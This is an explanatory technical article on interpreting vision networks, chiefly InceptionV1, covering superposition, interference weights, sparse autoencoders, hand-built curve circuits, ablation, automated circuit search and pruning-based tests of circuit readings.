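The weights show that a car raises the activation of these dog neurons, but not why training produced this arrangement. Olah and colleagues believe that it saves neurons for more important tasks. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two don't appear together. The published circuit shows the car signal entering the dog neurons, but they didn't trace a later neuron that separates it out again. The weights are also consistent with other explanations. If many of the training photographs showed dogs in cars, for example, a car would be useful evidence for a dog.

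### Three features in two neurons

Suppose neuron N₁ detects terriers, neuron N₂ detects poodles, and a car activates both. Three neurons in the next layer recover the three features:

car = max(0, N₁ + N₂ − 1)

terrier = max(0, N₁ − N₂)

poodle = max(0, N₂ − N₁)

| Image | N₁ | N₂ | N₁ + N₂ | Car | Terrier | Poodle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrier | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
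| Poodle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Terrier, twice as strong | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Terrier and car | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Terrier and poodle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A terrier adds 1 to the car neuron's sum even when there is no car. The bias of −1, followed by the ReLU, removes this interference. The bias can't remove more than 1, so an unusually strong terrier activation still makes the car neuron fire. A terrier and a poodle at the same position produce exactly the same activations as a car, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases.

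Interference shrinks when a feature is spread over more neurons. If a car activates 25 breed neurons at 0.2 each, and the car neuron adds them up with weights of 0.2, the sum is 25 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 1. A single breed, which activates its own neuron at 1, gives only 0.2, so five breeds would have to appear at once to match a car. A bias of −0.2 removes the interference from one breed and leaves 0.8 for the car.

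This is an example of a general geometric fact that Olah and colleagues mention. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

### When training produces superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training really produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers and then recover it:

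h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The features were artificial and independent, and the researchers varied how often each one was zero. A network with five features and two hidden numbers stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

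Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than they had hidden numbers. The training loss explains the difference. Write W_i for the direction of feature i. When feature i is fully active and nothing else is, its contribution to the error on feature j is proportional to:

max(0, W_j · W_i + b_j)²

A negative overlap between the two directions causes no error, because the ReLU removes it. A negative bias removes small positive overlaps too. In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of length 1 adds 0.31 to each neighbour's sum, and a bias of −0.31 would cancel this. When several features are active at once, their interference adds up, so superposition helps only when features are rare.

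This supports the explanation for the car circuit, since most positions in most photographs contain neither a car nor a dog. But Elhage and colleagues found it very unclear what generalizes from their models to real networks. One difference is that their hidden numbers could be negative, which allowed opposite pairs. InceptionV1's activations come after a ReLU, so a neuron can't store dogs as positive values and cars as negative ones.

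Real features are also correlated. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a network can use these correlations to arrange features so that much of the interference reinforces the signal. A car detector could share neurons with a road detector because cars and roads often occur together, which is the opposite of the reason proposed for cars and dogs. Finding two features in one neuron therefore doesn't show which reason applies.

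### Twenty-five connections in one weight

If two neurons each represent five features, one weight sets all 25 possible connections between those features. A positive weight that lets cars in the first neuron excite wheels in the second also makes the other 24 connections excitatory. The network has to use other neurons to cancel the unwanted ones.

This makes individual weights easy to misread. In the example with two neurons, the terrier output has a weight of −1 from N₂, whose main meaning is "poodle". The weight keeps the terrier output off when there is a car, but a reader would probably conclude that the breeds compete, much as the left- and right-facing dog heads do. If cars never appeared in the input, the terrier output could copy N₁.

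*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) reports an experiment on inhibition of this kind. Four small networks, with 12, 10, 8 and 6 hidden neurons, learned to compute the absolute values of six independent inputs. Twelve neurons are enough to give each input its own pair, as in ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With fewer, the features had to share neurons, and inputs increasingly excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. Researchers can identify this inhibition as a side effect in a toy model because they know which inputs should affect which outputs, but in InceptionV1 they would have to infer it. One clue the paper suggests is that inhibition caused by superposition should affect several features at once.

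Olah and colleagues hoped researchers could eventually "unfold" a network, turning its polysemantic neurons into pure features, or train networks without polysemantic neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

Gorton tried the first of these with the sparse autoencoders that turned up the missing curve detectors, training them on all five layers of early vision. At each position, they approximate the layer's activations x as:

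x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i

Each d_i is a direction in the layer, and f_i(x) is how active that feature is. Training reduces the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total feature activation, so only a few features are active at a time. There are twice as many features as neurons in conv2d0, four times as many in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b.

Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, favouring those with large activations because most positions show background and produce small activations. Gorton trained each autoencoder on 5 billion activations. The analysis covered only the 3×3 branch in mixed3a and only the 5×5 branch in mixed3b. The 96 neurons of the 5×5 branch became 768 features.

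The added curve detectors are the clearest result because the test uses drawn curves with known angles and radii, so the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a picture.

Gorton also split several neurons into clearer parts:

| Neuron | Earlier description | Main features found |
|---|---|---|
| 44 in conv2d1 | Uncategorized | Brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast, complex Gabors |
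| 376 in mixed3b | Boundary, preferably with fur on one side | A general boundary and a boundary with fur |
| 359 in mixed3b | Two curves in very different orientations | Each curve separately, and a double curve |

Gorton suspected that the autoencoder had failed to fully separate the double curve feature into two single curves, so Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty increased, the double curve feature grew weaker and the two single curves grew stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also means the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton called the work "a very early report" and presented these cases as examples, without measuring how many neurons split this well.

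Gorton didn't read the connections between the new features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* traced a few connections in later layers by removing features rather than reading weights. For example, the animal-face feature in mixed4c leads to mixed4d features for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs. The paper also credits Gorton with finding a circuit between mixed5a and mixed5b in a later blog post.

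That study trained each autoencoder on a whole layer because Gorton's work had shown that many features spread across branches. This spread makes the weights awkward to read, because a feature that combines neurons from the 3×3 and 5×5 branches has kernel slices of two sizes and is computed through two different bottlenecks.

### Splitting a neuron by its incoming weights

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations, so connections between its features can't account for everything the network does. Splitting a neuron's own weights avoids this. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) does so for a late layer of ResNet-50, where one channel responded to both digital clocks and cauliflowers through largely different inputs.

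They replaced the channel with three new ones. The first omits inputs that matter mainly for cauliflowers, the second omits those that matter mainly for clocks, and the third omits both. Adding the first two channels counts the shared inputs twice, so the network subtracts the third, which restores the original value exactly.

They then did the same for every channel in the layer that met their definition of polysemantic, and tested the results on new photographs. On photographs from the first category, the matching channel was 114% as active as the original, and the other was at −9%. For the second category, the figures were 125% and −21%. Two unrelated meanings can therefore have mostly separate incoming weights. But the method relies on category labels, so it may work less well in early layers, where features such as curves don't belong to any category.

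In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) removed the need for labels. They take the positions that activate a neuron most and multiply each incoming weight by the input's activation there. They then group positions with similar results and split the neuron's weights among subunits, one for each group. The subunits' weights add up to the original ones, so the network's output stays the same. On DINOv2, a vision transformer, accuracy remained at 84.3%, whereas substituting the output of a basic sparse autoencoder reduced it to 77.6%. Most newer autoencoders gave 81% to 83%.

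DUNE works on linear layers and 1×1 convolutions. In InceptionV1, it would apply to the bottlenecks, whose polysemantic channels the circuits researchers preferred to skip, but not to the 3×3 and 5×5 convolutions after them.

Both methods separate a neuron's inputs but not its output. They add the parts back together, so the next layer still receives a single number. A later neuron therefore applies the same weight to the clock part and the cauliflower part, even if only one of them is useful to it.

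### Weights that connect unrelated features

Even a perfect list of features wouldn't make the connections between them clean. In the terrier and poodle example, the true features are known, so we can multiply each feature's direction by the weights into each output:

| Feature | Car output | Terrier output | Poodle output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrier | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Poodle | 1 | −1 | 1 |

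Treating the car as a direction fixes one misreading, because the car's connections to the dog outputs are now 0. But the terrier feature still has a connection of 1 to the car output, as strong as its connection to the terrier output. This connection exists only because the two features share a neuron, and the bias normally hides its effect.

Researchers call the product of weights between two features a virtual weight. If it doesn't help the network, they call it an interference weight. The weights from the car neuron to the dog neurons in InceptionV1 may look like interference weights, but if the proposed explanation is right, they are useful because they store the car feature in those neurons. On that explanation, they are confusing only because the neurons are labeled "dog".

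In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah and colleagues studied this by reinterpreting the networks of Elhage and colleagues. They trained a network to pass 100 features through 20 numbers. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself, so 100 of the 10,000 virtual weights are useful and the rest are interference. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two.

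In the first network, the useful weights were also larger, so a reader could have ignored the small ones. To make the problem more realistic, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce a random pattern of connections, with 128 features represented by only 16 numbers. Only about 200 of its 16,384 virtual weights matched a connection in the original pattern. Some interference weights were as large as useful ones, so size no longer separated the two.

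The most direct way to find a useful weight is to remove it and check whether the error rises. This is too slow for large models, so Olah and colleagues compared scores that are faster to compute, such as a weight's size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. The scores were much better at finding the weights that mattered most than at finding every useful weight. The researchers described the work as very preliminary, like experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

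*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports a more successful attempt on the same kind of toy model. Its method learns which virtual weights to keep, and setting the others to zero gave a lower error than the complete network. So at least in a toy model, some interference weights increase the error, and researchers can find and remove them.

### Interference in a one-layer language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* moved from toy models to a small transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. The researchers rewrote the transformer as about 331 million virtual weights between text tokens (words or pieces of words), positions, learned features and predictions.

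They measured a weight's effectiveness by how much removing it changes the model's predicted probabilities, and its helpfulness by how much removing it increases the prediction error.

In the capitalized word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the predictions instead supports "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight changes a prediction, the prediction gets worse. It is roughly a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh it. Sorting by effectiveness removed "utions" from the top of the list and moved "E" up to second place.

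Large weights were sometimes helpful. A feature for Chinese text, for example, had its largest weights to features for pieces of Chinese characters. A reader who looked only at the weights couldn't have known whether large weights were typically helpful or misleading.

The researchers removed weights in order of effectiveness to see how much of the model was unnecessary. The original model's prediction error was about 3.38 nats.

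| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | about 99 million | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | about 50 million | 0.07 nats |

Removing the same fractions of weights based on their size did much more damage. But 50 million weights is still 17 times the number of parameters in the original model, and keeping only 1% of the virtual weights seriously harmed the model's predictions.

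A better score would probably not have helped much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, but many of these values were too small to distinguish from zero. The most helpful 2.4% supplied 90% of the total benefit. Even that share amounts to about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of original parameters. The researchers suspect that tokens and learned features are the wrong units, and that describing the model in other units would require fewer connections.

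They could identify individual interference weights and remove many ineffective ones, but the model was still too complex to read. Another approach is to look for better units by dividing the weights themselves into components, only a few of which matter for any one input. According to the 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has tested whether this separates intended connections from interference in a case where the interference is known.

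### How much of this applies to InceptionV1

The bottlenecks in InceptionV1 are enough to cause interference weights, even without polysemantic neurons in the layers being read. A bottleneck keeps the network from setting each expanded weight independently, so improving one connection also shifts others, and some of those shifts probably have no purpose. Some of the small weights in the published diagrams may have arisen this way, and so may some of the larger ones.

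*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) treats the bottlenecks of small vision networks as a source of interference for the same reason. Its method uses an activation function originally introduced to make transformers easier to interpret. The goal is to reduce interference without eliminating it, on the expectation that removing all of it would hurt performance.

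Comparing trained networks can also help distinguish interference weights from useful ones, because useful weights should recur across networks while interference weights should differ. The high-low frequency detectors have the same two groups of inputs in three other networks, so interference is an unlikely explanation for their main weights. Most of the other published circuits haven't been checked this way at the level of weights.

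Neither the language model's percentages nor the exactness of its virtual weights applies to InceptionV1. The language model's components add their outputs to a shared running total, which later components read with no ReLU in between. In InceptionV1, a sparse autoencoder is applied to activations after each neuron's ReLU. Multiplying the weights from a mixed3a feature to a mixed3b feature therefore skips at least one ReLU, and two in the branches with a bottleneck before the larger convolution. A misleading connection could come from superposition, the skipped ReLUs or both.

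InceptionV1 has the advantage of being small. Only 12,288 kernel slices connect conv2d1 to conv2d2, with no bottleneck between them, so a researcher could remove each slice in turn and measure the change in classification error. With 2,000 photographs per slice, this would take about 25 million runs of the network, or about 20 passes through the ImageNet training set. But 2,000 photographs might be too few to detect the effect of one slice. In the language model, a single weight typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others, and the researchers averaged over a billion tokens to estimate whether the sampled weights helped overall.

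## Testing the readings: hand-written weights, edits and automated searches

Superposition, skipped ReLUs and a long tail of small weights can all make a plausible reading wrong, and looking at the same weights again won't reveal the mistake. Researchers have therefore rebuilt a circuit by hand, removed parts of others, and checked whether automated searches find the same circuits that people did.

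The most ambitious of these tests concerns the ten curve detectors in mixed3b. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata and colleagues read an algorithm from the weights, then wrote the weights of a new network that carries it out.

### The curve-detection algorithm

The algorithm builds curve detectors in stages. Gabor filters feed into rough line detectors called proto-lines. These feed into lines and early curves, which feed into the curve detectors of mixed3b.

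At each stage, a detector has positive weights from detectors of simpler shapes that lie along its outline, each at the angle of the tangent (the straight line that just touches the curve at that point). Where early curve detectors feed into later ones, those with the opposite orientation inhibit the later detector.

A small model shows how lines can make a curve. Suppose a detector for an arch looks at three positions from left to right, and line detectors report whether the line at each position is rising, flat or falling:

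z = rising_left + flat_centre + falling_right − falling_left − rising_right

| Image | Left | Centre | Right | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | rising | flat | falling | 3 |
| Arch with its right end hidden | rising | flat | nothing | 2 |
| Straight horizontal edge | flat | flat | flat | 1 |
| Upside-down arch | falling | flat | rising | −1 |

The straight edge produces a weak response because it matches the tangent at the top of the arch. The real detectors also respond weakly to straight edges in a narrow band of orientations. They respond to tight curves over a wider range of orientations than to shallow ones. The algorithm also explains this difference, since a tight curve contains more tangent directions.

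The real circuit has more parts than this. For example, conv2d2 contains neurons that respond to several nested curves at once, and the circuits researchers believe these help later detectors respond to curves of many radii.

### The hand-written network

Chris Olah wrote the first version of the artificial network, and Nick Cammarata expanded it for the article. According to Olah's slides, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, compared with about 676,000 weights in the first five layers of InceptionV1.

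Equivariance lets a small program set so many weights. It cuts what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50, to the equivalent of roughly 1,000 parameters.

The program set the weights by rule, without copying them from InceptionV1. Cammarata and colleagues then tested both sets of curve detectors on drawings of curves with a range of radii and orientations, and found that the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones. This is good evidence that the reading contains a working algorithm, because a vague or badly incomplete account of the weights would probably not have produced a network that behaves this way.

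The artificial detectors are less robust to colour and texture than the natural ones. This suggests that the reading leaves out some of how shape neurons gradually incorporate more sophisticated neurons for texture and other surface properties, which Cammarata examined in the early layers. The hand-written network reproduces the circuit's geometry better than it reproduces this process.

Photographs would be a harder test than drawn curves. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand to see what activates neuron 379, one of the ten natural detectors. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average activation. Some of the rest came from faint curves he missed, and some may have come from noise or other features. Tests with curves drawn on a plain background can't show whether the artificial neuron would respond to the same photographs.

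The comparison also can't show that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm as the artificial network, because different algorithms can give the same responses to drawn curves. The tangent pattern in InceptionV1's natural weights suggests that it does, and the artificial network shows that this algorithm is enough to detect curves.

No one appears to have published a test in which the artificial neurons replace the natural ones inside InceptionV1. Such a test would show whether the artificial neurons work well enough for the rest of the network. If accuracy fell only on photographs with strong textures, the missing texture connections would be the likely cause. A fall on all photographs would be harder to interpret, because later layers also depend on the size of the activations, and those of the artificial neurons might simply be too large or too small.

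### Removing the head-and-neck detector

At a 2020 computer vision conference, Olah presented a different kind of test, which removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector. The reading had predicted which animals the network would then misclassify, so the result is more informative than a general fall in accuracy would be.

The slides give no effect size, so we don't know whether the network failed on most right-facing animals or only a few. They also don't report how the network did on left-facing animals, or what happened when the researchers removed another neuron from the same layer. Without those comparisons, it is hard to tell how specific the damage was.

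Removing part of a network can show that the part matters, and reconstructing it from a proposed algorithm can show that the algorithm is sufficient. Neither test rules out other contributions. Suppose a curve detector computes max(0, A + ½S), where A is the input from connections that researchers have read and S is the input from connections they haven't. Their reconstruction computes max(0, A).

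| Image | A | S | Natural neuron | Reconstruction | Natural neuron without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn curve | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Curve in a photograph | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Fur | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On drawn curves, the reconstruction matches the neuron's response perfectly, and removing A eliminates that response. Both tests succeed even though the reading leaves out the neuron's response to fur.

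Removing a part can also have no effect even when the part does what the reading claims. If two detectors each provide enough evidence to recognize a right-facing dog, the network can lose either one without making a mistake, and only removing both would show that it uses them.

Removing a whole neuron is not a very precise test of a reading, because the neuron could matter for reasons unrelated to the weights in the diagram. Changing particular weights would be more precise. In the head-and-neck neuron, for instance, mirroring the kernel slice from the head detector while leaving the others alone should make the neuron prefer a head on the wrong side of the neck. If it didn't, the reading would be incomplete.

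The curve detectors are slightly excited by short lines at right angles to the curve, an effect the circuits researchers call "combing". Combing may be useful, perhaps because wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim, or it may be a side effect of a convenient way to wire the circuit. The researchers thought they could remove it by editing the weights. If the detectors then worked equally well on photographs, combing would be more likely to be a side effect.

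### An automated search finds the car circuit

Reading circuits by hand is slow, and whoever chooses which connections to read may overlook others. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) developed an automated search and tried it on the car circuit from *Zoom In*. In that circuit, neuron 447 in mixed4c detects cars using mixed4b neurons for windows, wheels and car bodies.

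Their method, Cross-Layer Attribution, starts from a set of photographs. It gives each pair of neurons in consecutive layers a score:

score(m → n) = average over photographs of |a_m| · ∂‖a_n‖/∂a_m

Here a_m is the activation of the earlier neuron m, and ‖a_n‖ is the overall size of the later neuron n's activations. The score is high if m is active on these photographs and increasing its activation would raise n's. The gradient is computed through the running network, so it accounts for the ReLUs, which a product of weights leaves out.

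The search picks a fixed number of neurons in each layer. It begins with the neurons that have the highest total scores, then goes back and forth through the layers, replacing neurons with others that connect more strongly to those already chosen. It stops when the selection no longer changes.

Rajaram and colleagues ran the search on 100 photographs of taxis, minivans, pickup trucks and sports cars, selecting five neurons per layer. It found all four neurons in the hand-read circuit. Five neurons picked at random from the 512 in mixed4b would include all three of the circuit's neurons in that layer only about once in two million attempts.

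A stricter comparison would use the five neurons that respond most strongly to cars. These might include the same three, and then the result would confirm the neurons' labels more than the connections between them. Rajaram and colleagues don't report this comparison for the car circuit.

The search also misses some of what the hand reading recovers. The score reduces each connection to one number, so it loses the positions of the windows and wheels. It also keeps the sign of the gradient, and the search takes the highest totals, so inhibitory connections make a neuron less likely to be selected. Such a search would be unlikely to find the inhibition between left- and right-facing dog heads.

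In other ways it recovers more, including additional neurons that respond to cars in all three layers it covered. The published circuit was therefore only part of how the network detects cars. One of those layers is mixed4d, where Olah and colleagues reported that the car signal spreads over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Rajaram and colleagues describe the extra neurons they found there as selective for car features, judging by the photographs that activate them most. These findings partly conflict, but both may be true if some neurons in mixed4d mainly detect cars and others mix cars with dogs. Nobody seems to have checked whether the two groups overlap.

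Finally, Rajaram and colleagues tested whether the circuit affects the network's answers. They ran the network on photographs of sports cars, replaced the activations along the circuit's paths with those from a photograph of a banana, and measured how much the output changed. It changed more than when they did the same to circuits chosen at random, by weight size, or by how strongly each neuron affected the car categories in the output.

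### Circuits in a network that recognizes pairs of objects

A circuit search on an ordinary network is difficult to judge because nobody knows the correct circuits. Rajaram and colleagues therefore created a dataset called CatFish, in which every image shows two objects on a plain background and the category is the pair, such as "tabby-pajama". They trained a copy of InceptionV1 to recognize 20 such pairs, made from ten kinds of object, and expected it to detect the individual objects as an intermediate step.

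For each object, they used 25 images to search the last three layers for a circuit. To test a circuit, they set its neurons in the first of these layers to zero and computed the next layer. They then restored the original value of every neuron in that next layer that wasn't part of the circuit. This blocks only what passes from one circuit neuron to another.

Cutting the circuit for sports cars made the network about equally likely to choose any category that contained a loafer when it was shown a sports car and a loafer. Apparently, it could no longer recognize the car but could still recognize the loafer. This result is closer to the standard of prediction that *Zoom In* proposed than a fall in accuracy would be, because it also shows what the network can still do.

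Neurons chosen for their high activations had a smaller effect than the automated circuits, and the two sets overlapped little. Some neurons evidently respond strongly to an object without contributing much to the network's answer. Neurons chosen by the size of their weights had almost no effect, like neurons chosen at random.

That last result may not test what the circuits researchers did, though it looks bad for reading weights. Rajaram and colleagues describe the method only as choosing the neurons with the largest weights in each layer. If the ranking ignored the object, it would choose the same neurons for tabbies as for pajamas, and there would be little reason to expect those neurons to form a circuit for either. Olah and colleagues started from a neuron they had already identified as a car detector and looked at the largest weights into it. This approach found the three neurons in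 mixed4b that the automated search later recovered.

The search also helped with an edit whose effect was measured. The image-and-text model CLIP can mistake a red traffic light for a green one if someone adds the words "green traffic light" to the photograph. Rajaram and colleagues found a circuit for text and removed it by cutting 6% of the connections in one layer. On 100 test images, accuracy on photographs with misleading text rose from 3% to 87%. This shows that the circuit matters and how large its effect is, whereas the head-and-neck result doesn't include an effect size.

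The researchers say the main limitation is that every layer of a circuit must have the same shape of connections and a number of neurons fixed in advance. The exact number seems to matter little, since consecutive circuits almost always shared at least 85% of their neurons when the researchers increased it in steps. But a person still has to choose the circuit's size, and a search set to return five neurons will return five even if the real circuit has two or fifty.

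### Pruning everything else away

Researchers can also test a circuit by keeping it and removing everything else. If the neuron still responds as before, the circuit is sufficient to produce that response. Hamblin and colleagues developed their pruning method partly in response to the car circuit. They asked "What justifies the choice of connections" and how much of the neuron's behaviour the simplified circuit would preserve.

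They didn't answer this for the car circuit, although one of the networks they pruned was a version of Inception. An easy experiment would be to keep only the three kernel slices that connect the window, wheel and car-body neurons to neuron 447, then compare its responses with the originals.

Their detailed examples come from AlexNet. The neuron they reduced to 13 kernel slices has a complicated feature visualization, but its strongest remaining connections showed that it mainly responds to a magenta dot to the right of centre. The automated circuit was useful because it corrected the label suggested by the visualization, as well as selecting the connections.

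Pruning split a circle detector into circuits for different arcs. Each circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at its own angle, so the neuron seems to build circles from separately detected arcs, as do the circuits that researchers had read by hand from InceptionV1's weights.

The detector also responded negatively to right-angled corners, even though a corner partly matches an arc. Pruning for these responses isolated separate circuits that inhibit the neuron. So inhibition helps it distinguish circles from squares, much as it helps the curve detectors reject the wrong orientation.

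How well a pruned circuit appears to work depends on the measure. Hamblin and colleagues used the absolute value of the correlation between the original and pruned responses. This measure ignores the size of the responses and even whether the pruned ones rise or fall as the original ones rise. If a neuron's responses to four photographs were 0, 1, 2 and 5, a circuit that gave 5, 4, 3 and 0 would get a perfect score. They also measured the correlation on the same 2,000 photographs they used to choose the connections, so the scores don't show how well a circuit would do on new photographs.

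Pruning too heavily can also disconnect a circuit. In a version of AlexNet trained to have many small weights, keeping 0.1% of the kernel slices left 80.7% of the circuits with no complete path from the image to the neuron. Keeping 1% left 5.7% disconnected. At these levels, a circuit can fail just because the method removed one necessary link, even if the other slices it kept were well chosen.

In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) applied a stricter test to AlexNet's output categories. They replaced a category's output in the full network with the output of its pruned circuit, then checked whether the network still classified new photographs correctly, subtracting false alarms from the score. With roughly half of the connections left, the circuits scored 47.5% on average, compared with 52.3% for the complete network. The hand-written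 curve detectors still need this kind of test, where the replacement has to work inside the network that used the original.

### Curves in later studies

Automated methods have also found something like the curve circuit in a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them instead of applying a series of convolutions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces how this network builds a feature for the upper half of a curve. Colour contrasts combine into lines, lines combine into a curve, and lines and curves combine into a more complex curve detector. The last step resembles the one in mixed3b, where lines and early curves combine into the final curve detectors.

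This is useful evidence that the sequence isn't peculiar to InceptionV1, but it is a single case, and it was interpreted with the earlier circuits in mind. It also doesn't show that the transformer uses the tangent pattern, because a model could build curves from lines arranged in other ways.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) questions whether the curve detectors in InceptionV1 are best described as ten separate neurons. Its method groups several directions in a layer into a block that can represent a continuous quantity. A single block was active for curves at every orientation and reconstructed the full circle of angles. The study therefore describes both the neurons and sparse autoencoder features as a "fractured view" of one underlying structure.

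The mathematics of angles shows how this can work. Two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, are enough to specify an orientation θ. A neuron that prefers the orientation θ_k can get its response from a weighted sum of them:

cos(θ − θ_k) = cos θ_k · cos θ + sin θ_k · sin θ

Ten neurons with different preferences would then give ten readings of the same two numbers. The block also contained faster-varying components, including one that repeats every 180 degrees. According to *Structuring Sparsity*, this component explains why some families of curve detectors respond the same way after a half turn.

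It might also explain the echoes in earlier layers. A neuron that computes max(0, cos θ + 1.5 · cos 2θ) gives 2.5 at its preferred orientation, 0 at 90 degrees, and a weak echo of 0.5 at 180 degrees. If the cos 2θ term became weaker than the cos θ term by mixed3b, the echo would disappear.

None of this contradicts the algorithm that Cammarata and colleagues read from the weights, which describes how earlier layers produce the neurons' responses. But a description of the connections between ten early and ten late detectors may be longer than necessary if the responses of both sets depend on a single angle.

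The study used curves because the right answer was thought to be known already. Other automated methods are also judged partly by whether they recover circuits that people have already described. This is a sensible way to test a new method, but it makes agreement weaker evidence for the original reading. Researchers might not publish a method that failed to find the curve detectors, or they might adjust it until it found them.

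Later layers often have no hand reading to compare with. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* attributes this to the number of polysemantic neurons there. It removed features and kept only the largest resulting change at each step, which produced a chain of features through the 5×5 branches of successive layers. The chain shows that each feature affects the next, but it leaves out anything else that contributes.

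### Looking for what a reading leaves out

Causal scrubbing addresses the omissions more directly. It replaces the activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs. If the explanation is complete, the network's behaviour should stay about the same. *Image Model Interpretability*, an undated list of research ideas, includes applying this technique to the curve circuit as an unsolved problem and warns that extending it to images would take significant conceptual effort.

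Part of the difficulty is finding suitable replacement images. If the explanation is right, two images with the same curve in the same place should be interchangeable, but photographs rarely match that closely. Researchers could avoid this problem by drawing one curve on many textures, though the results would apply only to drawn curves.

A simpler version would use the connections from mixed3a to neuron 379. Researchers would keep the activations of the line and early curve neurons included in the reading, replace those of all other mixed3a neurons with activations from a random photograph, and compare neuron 379's responses before and after. If the responses barely changed, the unread connections would matter little for this neuron. If the neuron began to respond to fur or stopped responding to faint curves, researchers could use the photographs on which its response changed most to choose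 which connections to read next.

Replacing activations with those from another photograph is better than setting them to zero, because small weights can have a large combined effect that is similar in every image. Suppose the unread connections lower the neuron's pre-activation by about 50 on most photographs. Setting them to zero would raise it by 50 and could make the neuron fire almost everywhere, even if those connections did not help distinguish one curve from another. Andrade and Konkle had a similar problem when pruning shifted the overall activation of their circuits, and they corrected it by adjusting the bias of each output unit. Replacement activations preserve the average effect of the unread connections, so the test measures only how much those connections help tell images apart.

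## How ReLU gating makes connections depend on the image

The result of a test with replacement activations can depend on the photographs used, even though the weights stay the same, because the effect of a connection that passes through a ReLU varies with the image. The connection can excite on one image, inhibit on another and have no effect on a third.

### Regions with fixed connections

Suppose L and R are the amounts of fine texture on the left and right of an image. Two ReLU neurons, P and Q, receive both, and an output neuron adds them:

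P = max(0, L − R)

Q = max(0, L + R − 2)

z = P + Q

P's gate opens when L is greater than R, and Q's gate opens when L + R is greater than 2. On a graph with L and R as axes, the boundary of each condition is a straight line. The two lines cross at (1, 1) and divide the graph into four regions.

| Open gates | Formula for z | Weight of L | Weight of R | Example (L, R) | z | z with both gates forced open |
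|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0.5, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Only P | L − R | 1 | −1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only Q | L + R − 2 | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2L − 2 | 2 | 0 | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Inside each region, the formula is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant). The expanded weights, 2 for L and 0 for R, are correct only in the last region. The zero weight suggests that R has no effect, but R inhibits the output neuron in one region and excites it in another.

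With more inputs, the lines become planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents, and the regions become convex shapes called polytopes. Two regions that share a boundary normally differ in one gate, so their weights differ only by the paths through that neuron. In the example, moving from "only P" to "both" adds Q's weights of 1 and 1. A later neuron's boundary is straight within each region of the earlier layers, but it can bend where it crosses into another region, because the later neuron's weights on the inputs change there.

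In InceptionV1, max pooling also switches between inputs, so within a region the same position must be largest in each pooling window. Local response normalization isn't affine even within a region, so the affine description is only approximate across the network's two normalization layers.

### Scaling activations without changing their direction

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed using groups of these regions, instead of neurons or directions, as the basic units for describing a network. They tested the idea on InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2.

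They used the PyTorch version of InceptionV1, which, unlike the original, has batch normalization. After training, batch normalization multiplies each pre-activation by a constant and adds another constant, so the network is still affine within a region. But its weights and region boundaries differ from those of the network that the circuits researchers studied.

In one experiment, researchers multiplied all the activations in a hidden layer by the same number and let the rest of the network run. This preserves the direction, since the activations keep the same proportions to each other. When they scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah, so the predicted category depends on the size of the activations as well as their direction.

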